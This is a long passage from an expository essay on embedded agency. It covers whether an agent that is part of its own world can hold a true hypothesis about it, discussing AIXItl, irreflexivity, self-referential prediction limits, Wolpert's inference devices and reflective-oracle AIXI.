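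Soares's conclusion is more cautious than his remark about zero probability suggests. He writes that agents inside their worlds will have to reason about environments they cannot compute, which he calls reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes. A predictor might hold the hypothesis "the mirror shows whether the count is odd or even" but be unable to run it in time, and so give each answer a probability of one half. It would then have the true rule among its hypotheses, but its forecasts would be no better than coin flips. In 2015 Soares judged that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

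### Whose steps count?

The figure of a billion steps is for a machine that performs one operation at a time. In Conway's Game of Life, the example in *The World Is Bigger!*, all cells update at once. A predictor built in such a world could run its million programs at the same time.

The predictor would still need more than 1,000 ticks per turn. A program that runs for 1,000 steps can use up to 1,000 memory cells, so a million programs may need a billion cells. A square of that many cells is about 31,600 cells wide. Nothing in the Game of Life can spread faster than one cell per tick, so a result from a corner takes at least 15,800 ticks to reach the centre. The actual time would be longer, because a working memory built from Life patterns takes many cells per bit. How far the predictor exceeds its limit depends heavily on the unit, since the excess is a factor of a million in sequential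 steps but has a minimum of about sixteen in ticks.

Some excess always remains, because the predictor has to wait for programs that use their full allowance and then combine the results. Soares's exclusion therefore holds for either unit, as long as the same unit applies to both the programs and the world. Measuring the world in ticks and the programs in sequential steps would make the comparison meaningless, since a sequential program may need billions of steps to reproduce one tick of a large world.

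Katayama (2018) argues in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that a sequential machine may be a poor choice for modelling the real world, which is vast and highly parallel. Katayama adds that an agent's computer is unlikely to be as parallel as its environment. If so, a real agent that simulates its surroundings falls behind mainly because so much happens at once, and a computer observing from outside would fall behind for the same reason.

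### What AIXItl actually limits

Soares gives AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI with two limits, t and l, as an example of his predictor. Katayama also describes AIXItl as cutting off candidate environments after a fixed time. The original construction differs from this description in a way that matters for the argument.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines a mixture like the one in Soares's argument, containing only environments with length at most l and running time at most t. But he finds an agent based on it practically useless, for a reason unrelated to being part of the world. In chess, the agent would match any player that searches all continuations by brute force within time t, but would use about 2^l times as much computation. Such a player is very weak when t is a reasonable amount of time.

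AIXItl puts the limits on policies instead. Each candidate policy is a program that proposes an action and estimates the future reward it will bring. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the policies that provably never overestimate their reward. It drops those longer than l bits and cuts off the rest after t steps per turn. On every turn, it runs the remaining policies and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. This again takes about t·2^l steps per turn, but AIXItl's own program is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits.

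An estimate counts as an "overestimate" if it exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's full mixture, which has no time limit. AIXItl is computable, so if the rest of its world is computable too, a program that simulates that world, including AIXItl, has positive weight in the mixture. The time-limited predictor gives such a program zero weight. AIXItl can benefit from the program's weight in the full mixture only through policies whose estimates it can prove are not overestimates. This is a serious restriction, but AIXItl does not assume that worlds like its own are impossible.

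Hutter also suggests that many classification problems and easily computed functions would fit a class with limits on length and time, but that games against a highly complex opponent and the chemistry of biomolecules might not. Those last two are hard to calculate in limited time, wherever the calculation takes place.

### Predicting without modelling the predictor

The alternating digits suggest a general strategy of forecasting the quantities that matter and leaving out the agent's own workings. A similar strategy comes up in the online post *World-models containing self-models*, which begins with a planning problem. A system learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and uses these predictions to search for the best sequence of actions. One action gives a high reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

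Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, an ordinary action earns 1, the tempting action earns 5, and doing nothing earns 0. The learned model includes the effects of each action but not the system's loss of choice. The search therefore computes a total of 50 for taking the tempting action at all ten steps. The system takes it on the first step and earns 5.

The post's remedy is a second model, which predicts the next state from the current state alone, with the system's own choices implicit in the prediction. To evaluate an action, the system uses the first model for one step and the second for the steps after that. It now expects the tempting action to earn 5 and then nothing. If its record suggests that it would take the tempting action on the next step anyway, taking an ordinary action first earns 6 in total, so the system waits. The same comparison applies until the last step, when it takes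 the tempting action and finishes with 14, the highest possible total.

A commenter summarized this as learning to predict a property X directly instead of modeling the world that contains the agent, and objected that it yields no integrated world model. If some feature of the agent's source code affects X, the agent cannot learn this until it runs that part of the code. The post's author disputed the summary, saying that the proposed world model does contain a model of the agent, approximate or exact. The commenter answered that the second model still doesn't reason about the source code. The time limit would also constrain such reasoning, because a hypothesis with t steps would have to reason about a computation of about 2^l·t steps. *Reflective oracles*, idealized devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device, solve much of the problem for agents with unlimited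 computing time, but the commenter saw no obvious equivalent for limited ones.

An example in Soares's paper shows what direct prediction lacks. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can do an enormous calculation to crack the box and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. An agent that records how long it calculates could learn from many such boxes that long calculations end with nothing, but if it meets only one box, it has to work out the danger from knowledge of its own hardware.

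So the objection is right about what the agent can understand, but it does not show that realizability fails. A predictor can have the true distribution of its observations and still be unable to predict how they would change if someone altered its code. The convergence theorems do not guarantee that ability for any learner, whatever its size.

### Irreflexivity

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* generalizes the time argument through irreflexivity, the principle that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more complex to compute than itself. Gelb argues that an environment that contains the agent is more complex than the agent, so the agent cannot model it perfectly and the setting is non-realizable. Gelb extends this conclusion to agents that modify themselves, which need a model of themselves, and to agents that predict each other. For example, Gelb argues that if a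 powerful predictor called Omega models Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because his model would have to include a perfect model of himself.

The weak point is the word "specify". The sentence "Run every program shorter than 20 bits for 1,000 steps and weigh the results" specifies a billion-step computation. A much slower machine could store that sentence but could not carry out the computation in time. Irreflexivity is therefore plausible as a claim about evaluating hypotheses but false as a claim about stating them. The same distinction applies to Bob. A program can contain its own full text, as a quine does, so Bob could have a perfect model of himself. But if he has to finish simulating himself before he acts, the simulated Bob has to do the same, and neither ever acts.

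Even for evaluation, the principle applies to computations and not to their results. A program that needs little compute can produce the same output as one that needs a lot, as in the case of the mirror that shows the predictor's current guess.

The essay introduces infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda. Gelb also quotes Kosoy's claim that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Here Kosoy treats each hypothesis as a candidate for the world, as Soares does in his remark about zero probability. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses credal sets. Each credal set is a set of probability distributions that serves as a single hypothesis, which can leave parts of the world undescribed.

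### Two functions that are hard to compute and easy to tell apart

A commenter on the essay accepted that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but asked when learning requires an exact simulation. The commenter's example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A *clique* is a group of points that are all joined to one another, and an *independent set* is a group in which no two points are joined. Some unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses about it:

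- the number is the size of the largest clique;
- the number is the size of the largest independent set.

Both functions are hard to compute. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all large graphs, and such a method would prove P = NP. But a learner that can choose a graph and ask for its number can still find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose it chooses five points with every pair joined. The largest clique has five points and the largest independent set has one, so the first hypothesis is true if the answer is 5, and the second is true if the answer is 1.

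The learner identifies the true rule with a single question, although it cannot evaluate either hypothesis in general. The commenter infers that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as a whole and not on the complexity of each hypothesis in it. This refutes any version of irreflexivity on which an agent can consider and confirm only hypotheses it can run.

The learner now has the true law but cannot predict the number for an arbitrary graph of 1,000 points, so its forecasts may remain poor. The example also depends on the learner being able to choose the question. If the graphs arrived at random, with each pair of 1,000 points joined or not by a coin toss, the largest clique and the largest independent set would both have about 15 points, so the learner would have trouble telling the hypotheses apart without doing the hard computation.

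Kosoy, apparently the author of the reply, accepts the point but considers it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Kosoy also argues that a class that people can specify in practice and feasibly learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. Kosoy's reason is that people build learning algorithms because they lack knowledge or cannot write all of it down, so they need a very broad class that assumes little, and searching such a class takes a lot of computation.

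Each of the classes discussed so far lacks at least one of the three properties. The two graph functions are easy to specify and to learn but do not describe a universe. Solomonoff's class is easy to specify and contains an exact description of any computable universe, but no computer can learn with it. Soares's time-limited class is learnable for small l, but it leaves out the world that runs it.

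The reply makes a strong case that practical learners will not have an exact description of the universe among their hypotheses, but the case doesn't depend on the learner being inside the universe. Kosoy had explained non-realizability in much the same way in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that no hypothesis describes the real world because the world is far more complex than any model could capture. The reply also leaves open whether a learnable class can contain the true observation distribution, as one does when the sensor reads alternating digits.

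## A world that does the opposite of what is forecast

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a forecaster that fails no matter how much memory or computing time it has, unlike the 40-bit agent, which had too little memory, and the time-limited predictor, which had too little computing time. This forecaster is like a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and deliberately choose a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

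Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. An agent can map a territory that includes the map as long as the territory "holds still", but here the territory changes depending on what the map shows.

### The contrary-world proof

We can reduce the road to a single bit. By noon, a device must answer the question "Will the road pass north of the hill?" The builders read the answer. If it is yes, they build to the south, and if it is no, they build to the north. Write y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The outcome is then 1 − y, and the forecast is correct only if

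y = 1 − y,

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. So no definite forecast is right. The proof says nothing about how the device arrives at y, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator and to AIXI. The record in the striped world ran into the same contradiction when the rule was that the hole contained the record with every bit swapped.

Limits from size and limits from self-reference have different remedies. Making the agent larger eases a limit from size. The agent in the row could have described any environment if it had 50 of the 100 cells instead of 40. More memory doesn't help the mapmaker, who can instead escape the limit from self-reference by keeping the map secret. The builders then can't deliberately contradict it, so even a guess might be right. A bystander who sees the published map needs only one bit of memory to forecast the road perfectly.

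The proof doesn't require an embedded agent either. Alexei's video game could prompt him for a forecast of its next move and then do the opposite of what he forecast. Embeddedness matters because it gives the world other ways to obtain a forecast, such as inspecting the agent's hardware or running a copy of its program.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a compiler that takes any algorithm for predicting what a quantum control protocol will do and builds a protocol whose controller runs that algorithm on the protocol's own description. The controller can then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so no algorithm is right about every protocol in a class that allows such constructions. The outcome is deterministic, and the paper attributes the limit to self-reference rather than quantum randomness. The controller doesn't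 need to be shown the prediction, but it does need enough computing power to work it out. A forecaster too large for the controller to copy is therefore safe from being contradicted this way, as long as its forecasts stay private.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The builders set out to refute the map, but a well-chosen question can have the same effect in a world where nobody is trying to refute it. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) starts from the set of all histories that the laws of a universe allow. An *inference device* has a set-up, which includes the question and anything programmed into the device, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device is part of the universe, so its set-up and conclusion are both facts about the history. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a set-up such that the device correctly answers "Does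 it have this value?" in every history containing that set-up.

An example in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three possible histories. In this version of it, the quantity is the weather at noon:

| History | Set-up | Device's answer | Weather | Correct reply to "Is your answer no?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear | no |
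| b | 2 | no | clear | yes |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy | yes |

In set-up 1, the question is "Will it be clear?", and the device answers correctly in both histories that contain that set-up. In set-up 2, the question is "Will it be cloudy?", and the device again answers correctly. It therefore infers the weather. The definition is lenient, because the device's answer in set-up 2 counts as correct even if it always answers no and happens to be in a history where no is right.

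However, the device cannot infer its own answer. In every row of the last column, the correct reply to "Is your answer no?" is the opposite of the device's answer. This would be true of any table, so every device has at least one quantity it cannot infer.

The question need not mention the device. In a deterministic universe, the states at 11 a.m. in which the device is answering yes lead to a particular set of states at noon. If we ask the device at 10 a.m. whether the universe at noon will be outside that set, the true answer is yes exactly when the device answers no at 11. Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts everything, contrary to one reading of a claim by Pierre-Simon Laplace. The result holds whatever the universe's laws are, even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine and even if someone has programmed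 the correct answer into the device.

The theorem is general, but it forbids very little. It rules out any single device being guaranteed to answer every question correctly, but another device may be able to infer the quantity that the first cannot. In a later paper, Wolpert proves that for any quantity with at least three possible values, some device can infer it. The two devices together count as a further device, which also has something it cannot infer. But few of the things people want to forecast are really questions about the forecaster's own answer, and Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant in practice.

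The definition allows the question, the answer and the event to occur in any order, so the theorem limits knowledge of the past and present as well as the future. It does not limit knowledge of the laws. The theorem takes the laws as given, and the device's program may contain them.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if neither restricts how the other is set up. If Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no, they cannot both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match, while Alice is right only if they differ. Gelb drew a similar conclusion about Bob and the predictor Omega from the complexity of modelling each other, but Wolpert does not compare the devices' sizes in his proof.

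### Breuer on measuring a system from inside

An older theorem is closer to a limit caused by size. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

*Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* (Mayburov, 2008) restates the theorem in terms of a map from states of the whole system to states of the observer. At least two states of the whole system correspond to the same state of the observer, so the observer cannot tell them apart. For classical systems, according to Mayburov, this is obviously because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

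This rules out little in the row of 100 cells, where an agent with 60 cells can copy the other 40 and so hold a correct description of the entire row. Any given contents of its 60 cells are compatible with 2^40 states of the row, and the copy is correct in only one of them. The contents alone don't exclude the other states. Even an agent with 99 cells would leave two possibilities. But if the laws guarantee that copying works, the states with a wrong copy never occur after copying, and the agent's description is exact.

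According to Breuer's theorem, no observer can tell every possible present state from every other. The theorem does not show that an observer must be wrong about the actual state, and it does not directly limit knowledge of the future or of the laws.

### Measurements that disturb what they measure

In *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2025) derive a different kind of limit, in which measuring an object changes it. Their world is deterministic and essentially classical. Every system in it, including the observer, has positions and momenta. The observer's knowledge consists of its own positions, like the reading of a pointer. It cannot read its own momenta directly, and it starts with no knowledge of the object.

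Suppose the object has position 5 and momentum 3, and the observer's pointer is at 0 with an unknown momentum of 2. When the observer measures the object's position, the pointer moves to 5, and the object's momentum falls by the pointer's momentum, from 3 to 1. The observer has learned the position exactly but has changed the momentum by an amount it doesn't know.

Measuring the momentum first leads to the same difficulty. The pointer reads 3, and the object's position shifts by the pointer's momentum, from 5 to 7. If a second pointer, with an unknown momentum of 4, then measures the position, it reads 7 and changes the object's momentum from 3 to −1. The object had position 7 and momentum 3 between the two measurements, so the observer ends up with an exact description of that past moment, but not of the object before the first measurement or after the second.

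The observer can't solve this by using a third pointer to measure the first pointer's momentum and correct for the shift, because the third pointer's own unknown momentum disturbs the first pointer's reading. Each further pointer has the same problem.

By the main theorem, an observer can learn several quantities in one measurement exactly when they are linear combinations of positions and momenta, or functions of such combinations, and every pair of the combinations has a *Poisson bracket* of zero. The Poisson bracket, an expression from classical mechanics, is zero for the positions of two different particles but not for the position and momentum of the same particle.

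The limit comes from the disturbance combined with the observer's ignorance of its own momentum. An observer with direct access to its whole state could correct for the disturbance and escape the limit. Size is not the cause, because one pointer is enough to measure any one linear combination, while adding more pointers never makes it possible to measure position and momentum together. The limit doesn't come from a liar paradox either, although Fankhauser and colleagues think a link to logical arguments about self-description is conceivable.

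The theorem limits knowledge of an object's state, and so limits any forecast that requires the full state. It does not limit knowledge of the laws, and Fankhauser and colleagues leave open what an observer in this world would conclude about the reality behind its readings. One of the observer's hypotheses could also be the true distribution of its observations. For example, if the unknown momenta follow some probability distribution, a hypothesis with that distribution gives the right probabilities for the shifts.

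### What the forecaster can still believe

Astronomers can announce an eclipse without affecting the moon, so the contrary-world proof does not apply to their forecasts. Even when a forecast affects the outcome, it can still be right. Suppose a radio station announces the share p of drivers who will take a bridge. Some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, and the actual share is 0.9 − 0.5p. If the station announces 0.6, the actual share will be 0.6. Wolpert points out that adaptive control theory refutes an older claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot allow for the effect of that person learning it. The contradiction arises only when no available forecast would be correct once announced.

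An agent can also announce something false while believing the truth. A mapmaker who knows that the builders go against the map, and who has decided to draw the road to the north, will correctly expect it to go south. For AIXI, the map is an action and the route is a percept. The rule "the road goes where the map does not" is about as simple as the environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains it. AIXI therefore has the true law of the road and the true observation distribution among its hypotheses, even though every map it publishes is wrong.

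The difficulty is more serious if the builders can read beliefs. Suppose a machine reads a Bayesian learner's final probabilities for the next bit and then outputs the less probable bit, or 0 if the two are equal. The learner gave each bit that occurred a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per turn. But by the earlier bound, its total loss would stay within a fixed limit if its class contained a hypothesis that predicted the whole sequence with certainty. Because the machine is deterministic, the true observation distribution is such a hypothesis, so the class does not contain it.

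Realizability does fail in this world, but not because the agent is smaller than the world. The argument applies to any prior over bit sequences, including Solomonoff's, and to a learner with unlimited memory and time.

Even this learner could know the law that the next bit is whichever one it considers less likely. But it can't use the law to forecast the next bit, because if it raises its probability for the bit the law implies above one half, the law then implies the other bit.

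An agent can be in the same position with a complete description of its world. Suppose the device that must answer by noon has the true laws and the exact starting state in memory, including its own program, which it can contain the way a quine does. If it simulates itself to predict its answer, it gets stuck in simulations within simulations, as Gelb's Bob would. It hasn't finished by noon, so it gives its default answer, yes, and the builders go south. The description implied all of this, including the default answer, and the device can confirm this in the afternoon. A faster computer would not have let it announce the right route, because the builders would have taken the opposite of whatever route it announced.

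Whether the device has a true hypothesis depends on the fourth premise of the argument from size, which requires an agent to hold each hypothesis worked out in full. The device has a true description of the laws and, through them, of the exact history. But the convergence theorems require each hypothesis to supply its probabilities before the observation arrives, and this description could not do that.

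### A forecast of 50 percent

Forecasting in probabilities can avoid some of these contradictions. Suppose the mapmaker announces a probability p that the road will go north, and the builders respond by going north with probability 1 − p. If the mapmaker announces 70 percent, the true probability is 30 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent is correct. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 1 − p, which has no solution when p must be 0 or 1 but has the solution 1/2 when p can be anything in between.

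Let F(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecast of p is announced. The forecast is correct when F(p) = p. If F is continuous, at least one correct forecast exists, because F(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

If F jumps, there may be no solution. Builders who go north whenever p is below 50 percent, and south otherwise, respond to a forecast of 50 percent by going south for certain. The machine that read the learner's beliefs had no solution either, because it always produced a 0 when the probabilities were equal. If it tossed a fair coin in that case, a learner that always forecast 1/2 would be right. The true observation distribution would then be that of a fair coin, which can be written in one line. The learner would still lose one bit per turn, but no forecaster whose beliefs the machine can read could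 lose less.

A device that can only say yes or no can choose its answer by tossing a fair coin. If the builders cannot foresee the result, then before the toss the road is equally likely to go either way. The device can privately believe this and be right, although its announced answer will still be wrong every time.

Chance elsewhere in the world doesn't help the device with a question about its own answer, because it is wrong about "Is your answer no?" in every history, however probable each one is. Wolpert finds that probabilities do weaken the theorem about two devices. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. Bob and Alice can both be right unless one is trying to match the other's answer while the other is trying to give the opposite one. If such combinations are rare enough, both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. But if the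 set-ups are independent and equally likely, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Bob and Alice can reach this limit with an accuracy of 1/2 each, by answering one of their two questions perfectly and guessing at the other.

Games lead to the same problem because each player's forecast of the other can affect what both of them do. Demski and Garrabrant note that realizability may be unrealistic in machine learning but can usually be assumed without contradiction, whereas in a game the assumption may be inconsistent. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors to win cannot both predict each other better than chance. But in the Nash equilibrium, where each plays every move with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and both can hold correct beliefs about the other's probabilities. The theory assumes these beliefs and does not explain how the players could learn them.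 Reflective oracles, which randomize where a fixed answer would be contradictory, extend the solution to agents that have to learn.

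## Ideal agents whose hypotheses include themselves

The best counterexample to the argument from size is a version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle. This ideal agent is part of its world and shares it with other agents as powerful as itself, yet its hypotheses include the true distribution of its observations. Ordinary AIXI also has unlimited memory and computing time, but its hypotheses don't include the true distribution when its world contains a second AIXI.

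### Why AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates rise towards the true value, but we may never be able to tell how close they are. The weighted average of all these hypotheses, which AIXI uses to make forecasts, is itself one of them.

No program can approximate AIXI's choices from below, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out. AIXI chooses between two actions by comparing their values. Suppose that after a year of computing, a program's estimates are 0.50 for one action and 0.48 for the other, and both can still rise. The second estimate may overtake the first tomorrow or never, so the program cannot determine which value is higher, and waiting longer may not help. A world that contains a second AIXI depends on choices like this, so no program can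 approximate that world's probabilities from below.

AIXI is too hard to compute for any of its own hypotheses to describe it. This is nearly the opposite of Emmy's problem, which is that she is too small to hold a model of her world.

### Predicting one's own actions

One possible repair is for the agent to predict its own actions along with its percepts, as joint AIXI does. Every action then counts as evidence, so hypotheses that predicted it gain weight, and so do their predictions about the next percept.

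This means that the hypotheses cover the agent's behaviour, but not that any of them describes it correctly. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, not by sampling from its own forecasts.

In the world that copies each action into the next percept, a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly can still lose weight in joint AIXI by predicting the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some adversarial sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole record of copied percepts falls to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit, while ordinary AIXI's stays bounded.

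Joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the prior prevents the failure in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely for random ones. In a world as simple as the copying one, the failure is not caused by a lack of room.

### Enlarging the class

Another repair is to add the missing hypothesis. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each considers a class of policies that the other might follow. If Alice's class lacks Bob's actual policy, we can add it. But this changes Alice's beliefs and may change her best policy, which Bob's class may then lack. Adding it there may change Bob's policy, and so on. The process ends only when the classes already contain the players' best responses to them.

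*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class with this property. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a player a higher score in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One further policy sets no round and starts defecting only if the other player does. A player who expects such an opponent has nothing to gain by cooperating once anyone has defected, so the player only has to choose when to defect first. The best response is therefore in the class, whatever the player's prior.

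Adding a single strategy to the class can remove this property. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks the opponent may be using it could have reason to cooperate again after a defection, to see whether cooperation resumes. Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat puts the best response outside the class, and that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

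Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this grain-of-truth condition in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players who meet it in a repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class that satisfies the condition.

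### An oracle that may toss a coin

More computing power alone does not let a player predict equally powerful players. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict another player who has one. A player with a stronger device could predict players with halting oracles, but not in general another player with the same stronger device.

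Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this hierarchy with an oracle that answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle. A query consists of a program and a number p, and it asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always finish, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
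- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may choose at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. It can refer to itself in the query because it can contain its own text, as a quine does. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

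| Chance of a yes (r) | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |

In the first two rows, the oracle should never answer yes, but it does at least 70 percent of the time. In the last two, it should always answer yes, but it usually or always answers no. Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. The program cannot predict the result by asking twice, because each answer comes from a separate toss.

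The builders in the contrary world lacked this remedy. Their response jumped from one extreme to the other at a forecast of 50 percent. The oracle's third rule fills such a gap by allowing every chance between the extremes at exactly that point. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can satisfy the rules for every program at once. The theorem guarantees consistent values for infinitely many interdependent probabilities, as the earlier crossing argument did for one.

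Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. As Wyeth and colleagues define the oracle, it treats the program's probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers all queries accordingly. Even programs that may never finish therefore have a complete set of probabilities. Another program can find these probabilities to any precision by repeatedly halving the range. Ten queries narrow a probability to an interval of width 1/1024. The program cannot reliably tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle may answer either way when asked to compare such a probability with 1/2.

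### Acting on a single query

The oracle lets an agent choose well without simulating anyone. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. Suppose the agent values money at the number of dollars divided by 25, which makes the actions worth 0.8 and 0.6. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.6 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.4

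and queries whether this probability is above one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. If the actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half and the agent could safely follow either answer.

The method also works when the outcome depends on another agent who is using it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. If each player tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish. With the oracle, each makes one query, and the oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it.

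The agents in this theory are embedded, meaning that the world is a program that contains their programs as ordinary parts, "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". The world might be a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, but with chance events and with laws that refer to the oracle.

### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

Leike and colleagues extend the construction to agents that learn. Their hypothesis class consists of every environment that a coin-tossing program with the oracle can produce. They prove that the weighted average of these environments is also in the class, and that for each environment in the class, some program with the oracle acts optimally. Such a program can therefore act as an optimal Bayesian agent that uses this class. If several of these agents share a computable world, each one's environment is in the class, so each has a grain of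 truth even though none is more powerful than the others.

The result appears to conflict with theorems by John Nachbar, who proved that certain reasonable conditions on a class of policies cannot all hold together. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class violates one of these conditions. It requires, roughly, that for every randomizing policy there is a deterministic one that always takes an action the randomizing policy had a fair chance of taking. Their class contains a policy that, at step t, asks the oracle what the t-th program in a fixed list is likely to do and then does the opposite, so no deterministic policy in the class can match it at every step. Nachbar's theorems don't apply to the class because of the same randomness that keeps the oracle consistent.

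The class also changes what happens to a learner whose beliefs its world can read. The earlier machine always output a 0 when the learner considered both bits equally probable. A machine that has to read the learner's probabilities through the oracle cannot follow that rule, because no program can reliably detect a tie. It can instead query whether the learner's probability of a 1 is above one half and output the opposite of the answer. This machine is one of the learner's hypotheses, so the learner's forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. They cannot converge while the learner favours one bit, because the machine then always outputs the other. From some turn onwards, the learner must therefore forecast exactly one half, at which point the oracle's nearly fair coin decides the bit and the learner has the true observation distribution.

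### How uncomputable is the oracle?

No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually come as close as you like to each answer's true probability, although you can never tell when they have.

Their program works in stages. At stage k it considers the first k queries in a fixed list, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^−k, and runs each program for at most k steps. At stage 3 there are nine possible values for each of three queries, or 729 candidate oracles. The program looks for a candidate that breaks none of the rules, as far as three steps can show, and refines it at the next stage. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries another candidate. It can go back to any given stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

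Ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable unless it is allowed to choose slightly suboptimal actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think reflective AIXI, the version with the oracle, improves computability as well as making the agent embedded. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the hypothesis class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any required precision, and everything in the class is limit-computable.

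### A true hypothesis and a bad policy

Like AIXI, an agent with the oracle may settle on a poor policy even when its hypotheses include the true one. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game or even that there is another player. The first agent's prior gives a high probability to worlds in which any departure from the pattern heads, heads, tails ends all future reward. The second agent's prior does the same for any departure from always playing heads. Neither agent ever departs from its pattern, so the first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three.

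Both could do much better. The first would win every round by always showing heads, and the second by showing tails, tails, heads. But neither risks testing its belief about what would happen if it played that way.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then samples again. The randomness makes the agent explore. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in an unknown computable game do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response approaches one.

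Players do not need artificial exploration if they know the game and it repeats. Wyeth and colleagues give the first full proof that ordinary Bayesian players with this class converge to an approximate equilibrium in such games. The 2016 paper had suggested this result without properly proving it. It had also required every player to know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

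Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs it supplies from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the oracle approach with joint prediction. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a probability distribution over the alternating sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, so it covers the agent's policy as well as its environment.

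A mixture ρ of such universes has a grain of truth if there is a constant C above zero such that, for every possible history x,

ρ(x) ≥ C · υ(x),

where υ is the true universe. A mixture that gives υ a prior weight of w meets this condition with C = w. The paper shows that ρ's forecasts of both actions and percepts then converge to those of υ with probability one. This is the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins again, applied to a sequence that includes the agent's own behaviour.

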